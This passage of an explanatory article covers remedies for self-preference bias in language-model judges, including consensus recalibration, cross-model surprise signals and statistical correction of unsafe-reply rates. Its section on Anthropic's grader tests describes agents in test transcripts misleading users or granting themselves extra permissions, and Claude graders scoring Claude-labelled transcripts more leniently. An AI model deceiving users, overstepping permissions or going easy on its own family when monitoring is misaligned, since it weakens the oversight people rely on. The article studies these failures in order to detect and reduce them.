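The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so with K = 32 the winner gains 16 points.

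*UDA* trains a small neural network to choose K and soften the result for each comparison. The network receives numerical summaries of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can detect when the winner resembles what the judge would have written. It might then lower K to 20 and count the win as 0.7, so that the winner gains only 4 points. The training uses no human labels and instead teaches the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

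Ten models wrote answers and rated their own and each other's. On a new set of 100 questions, before recalibration, the models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. After recalibration, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above, and the spread between judges fell by 63.4%.

Those figures mainly show that the training worked, because its goal was agreement. Human ratings, which were not used in training, provide better evidence. The judges' average correlation with those ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is a substantial gain but concerns the ranking of only ten models.

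Relying on consensus can spread a bias that most judges share, as *UDA* acknowledges. If most judges prefer long answers, the average favors them too, and recalibration moves the other judges toward that preference. It can also make an unusually good judge less accurate. The method therefore suits judges with different biases better than judges with the same one.

### Another model's surprise as a warning

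None of these remedies helps much when a judge assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. A second model may at least signal a possible error, even if it doesn't judge the answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used perplexity to measure how unlikely one model's answer was according to another model. Perplexity may also lead a judge to favour its own text, but here a different model calculated it.

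In one example, Llama 3 8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns a low probability to "1942", which marks the answer as a likely error. The check takes little compute because Qwen2.5-7B reads the answer only once and generates no text.

On multiple-choice questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The author model's own uncertainty reached only 0.59. The gain was largest for OLMo-7B. Its own uncertainty was almost useless for detecting its errors (0.50), while Qwen2.5-7B's surprise detected them well (0.90). The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first on this task.

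The results were less consistent elsewhere. When Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions with a source text, its own uncertainty scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B's surprise. On school maths problems, surprise scored only about 0.65 to 0.70 in several pairs. Surprise can also be high when a correct answer is worded unusually. Gorbett and Jana still found surprise a far better guide than asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct.

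*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares the meaning of several models' answers instead. Suppose a model attributes the tight chest to heartburn every time it is asked. Its answers have an average similarity of 0.95, so asking it again would not reveal a problem. Their similarity to other models' answers, most of which recommend an ambulance, is only 0.40. The difference, 0.55, is the warning signal.

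Across ten tasks and five models of similar size, combining this signal with a model's own inconsistency identified errors better than using inconsistency alone. Generating two answers from each of five models takes about as much compute as generating ten from one. The signal was most useful for questions with a single correct answer, and it was strongest where a model was most consistent. Another model judged which answers were correct, so the labels contain some errors.

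Neither study measured self-preference. Their methods could send suspicious outputs to a person or a stronger judge, but would not detect an error that all the models share.

### Correcting the totals

Sometimes a developer needs only a reliable total, such as the share of a model's replies that are unsafe. If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct the share it reports. Let q be the reported share, se the judge's sensitivity and sp its specificity. The judge flags unsafe replies at the rate se and safe ones at the rate 1 − sp:

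q = true rate × se + (1 − true rate) × (1 − sp)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (q + sp − 1) ÷ (se + sp − 1)

In the earlier example, a judge caught 75% of its own model's unsafe replies, raised no false alarms and reported an unsafe rate of 7.5%. The formula gives the true rate, 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 10%. Using the 90% sensitivity measured on the other model's replies instead gives 0.075 ÷ 0.90 = 8.3%, which removes only a third of the error.

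If the judge also flags 2% of safe replies, the formula still gives 10% with the right sensitivity and 8.3% with the wrong one. The developer has to calibrate the judge on the judge's own outputs, presented the way they will be in use, because self-attribution bias can change its error rates.

Calibration takes a fair amount of labelling. If one reply in ten is unsafe, people must check about 1,000 replies to find 100 unsafe ones. They can't check only the replies the judge flagged, because sensitivity also depends on the unsafe replies it missed. Even with 100 unsafe replies, a measured sensitivity of 75% has a margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate of unsafe replies could be from about 9% to 11.3%.

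A random sample of 1,000 labelled replies gives a direct estimate of the unsafe rate, so the correction is useful mainly when the judge then grades many more. It becomes unreliable when se + sp is close to 1, meaning the judge is barely better than guessing. The correction changes only the estimated total, so unsafe replies that the judge missed still reach users.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate how many points a judge adds when it scores its own output, and a developer could likewise subtract that amount. This would correct the average score, but not individual scores if the bias varies from one answer to the next.

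### How Anthropic tests its graders

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, including in automated audits before release. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test of whether the reviewing model is too lenient towards other Claude models.

The tested model scored how safely an AI agent had behaved in a set of artificial transcripts. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another developer's model. A weaker Claude model had produced all of them, so any difference in score came from the label.

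Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of four versions of the test. The difference in scores was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It was under 0.1 points and not statistically significant for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

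This is good evidence that the label had little effect on the stronger models. It doesn't show whether they favour their own work when nobody names the author, because the graders, by design, never saw their own output.

The question also matters for tools that other developers can use. In Petri, an open-source set of tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model simulates situations and another judges the transcripts. Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. Anthropic released it with results for 16 leading models on four behaviours, including self-preferential bias.

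### The remedies compared

The effects below come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes don't give a ranking.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel from several families | GPT-5's ratio on code fell from 20.15 to 4.18, with no clear change on checkable instructions | Several verdicts per output | Errors that most judges share |
| Dropping disputed checklist items | Less self-preference on checkable instructions | Loss of items that may matter | Items that most judges get wrong |
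| Two synonyms in the judge's own answer | Significantly fewer wrong votes for itself | An extra model to edit the text | Preference for claims the judge believes |
| Steering, authors hidden | Reversed 97% of wrong votes for itself, but also 47% to 87% of right ones | Access to the model's internals | A judge that may be less accurate |
| Fine-tuning the judge | Reversed 49% of wrong votes for itself and 11% of right ones | Labelled examples and training | About half of the wrong votes |
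| Five separate choices | Bias fell by 31.5% on average | Longer verdicts | Most of the bias in three of four models |
| Recalibration by consensus | Largest overrating fell from 56% to 4% | Several judges and a trained network | Biases that most judges share |
| Another model's surprise | AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the author model's own uncertainty | One reading by a second model | Errors that both models make |
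| Correction for error rates | Recovers the true total if the error rates are right | Labelled outputs from the same model | Every individual wrong verdict |
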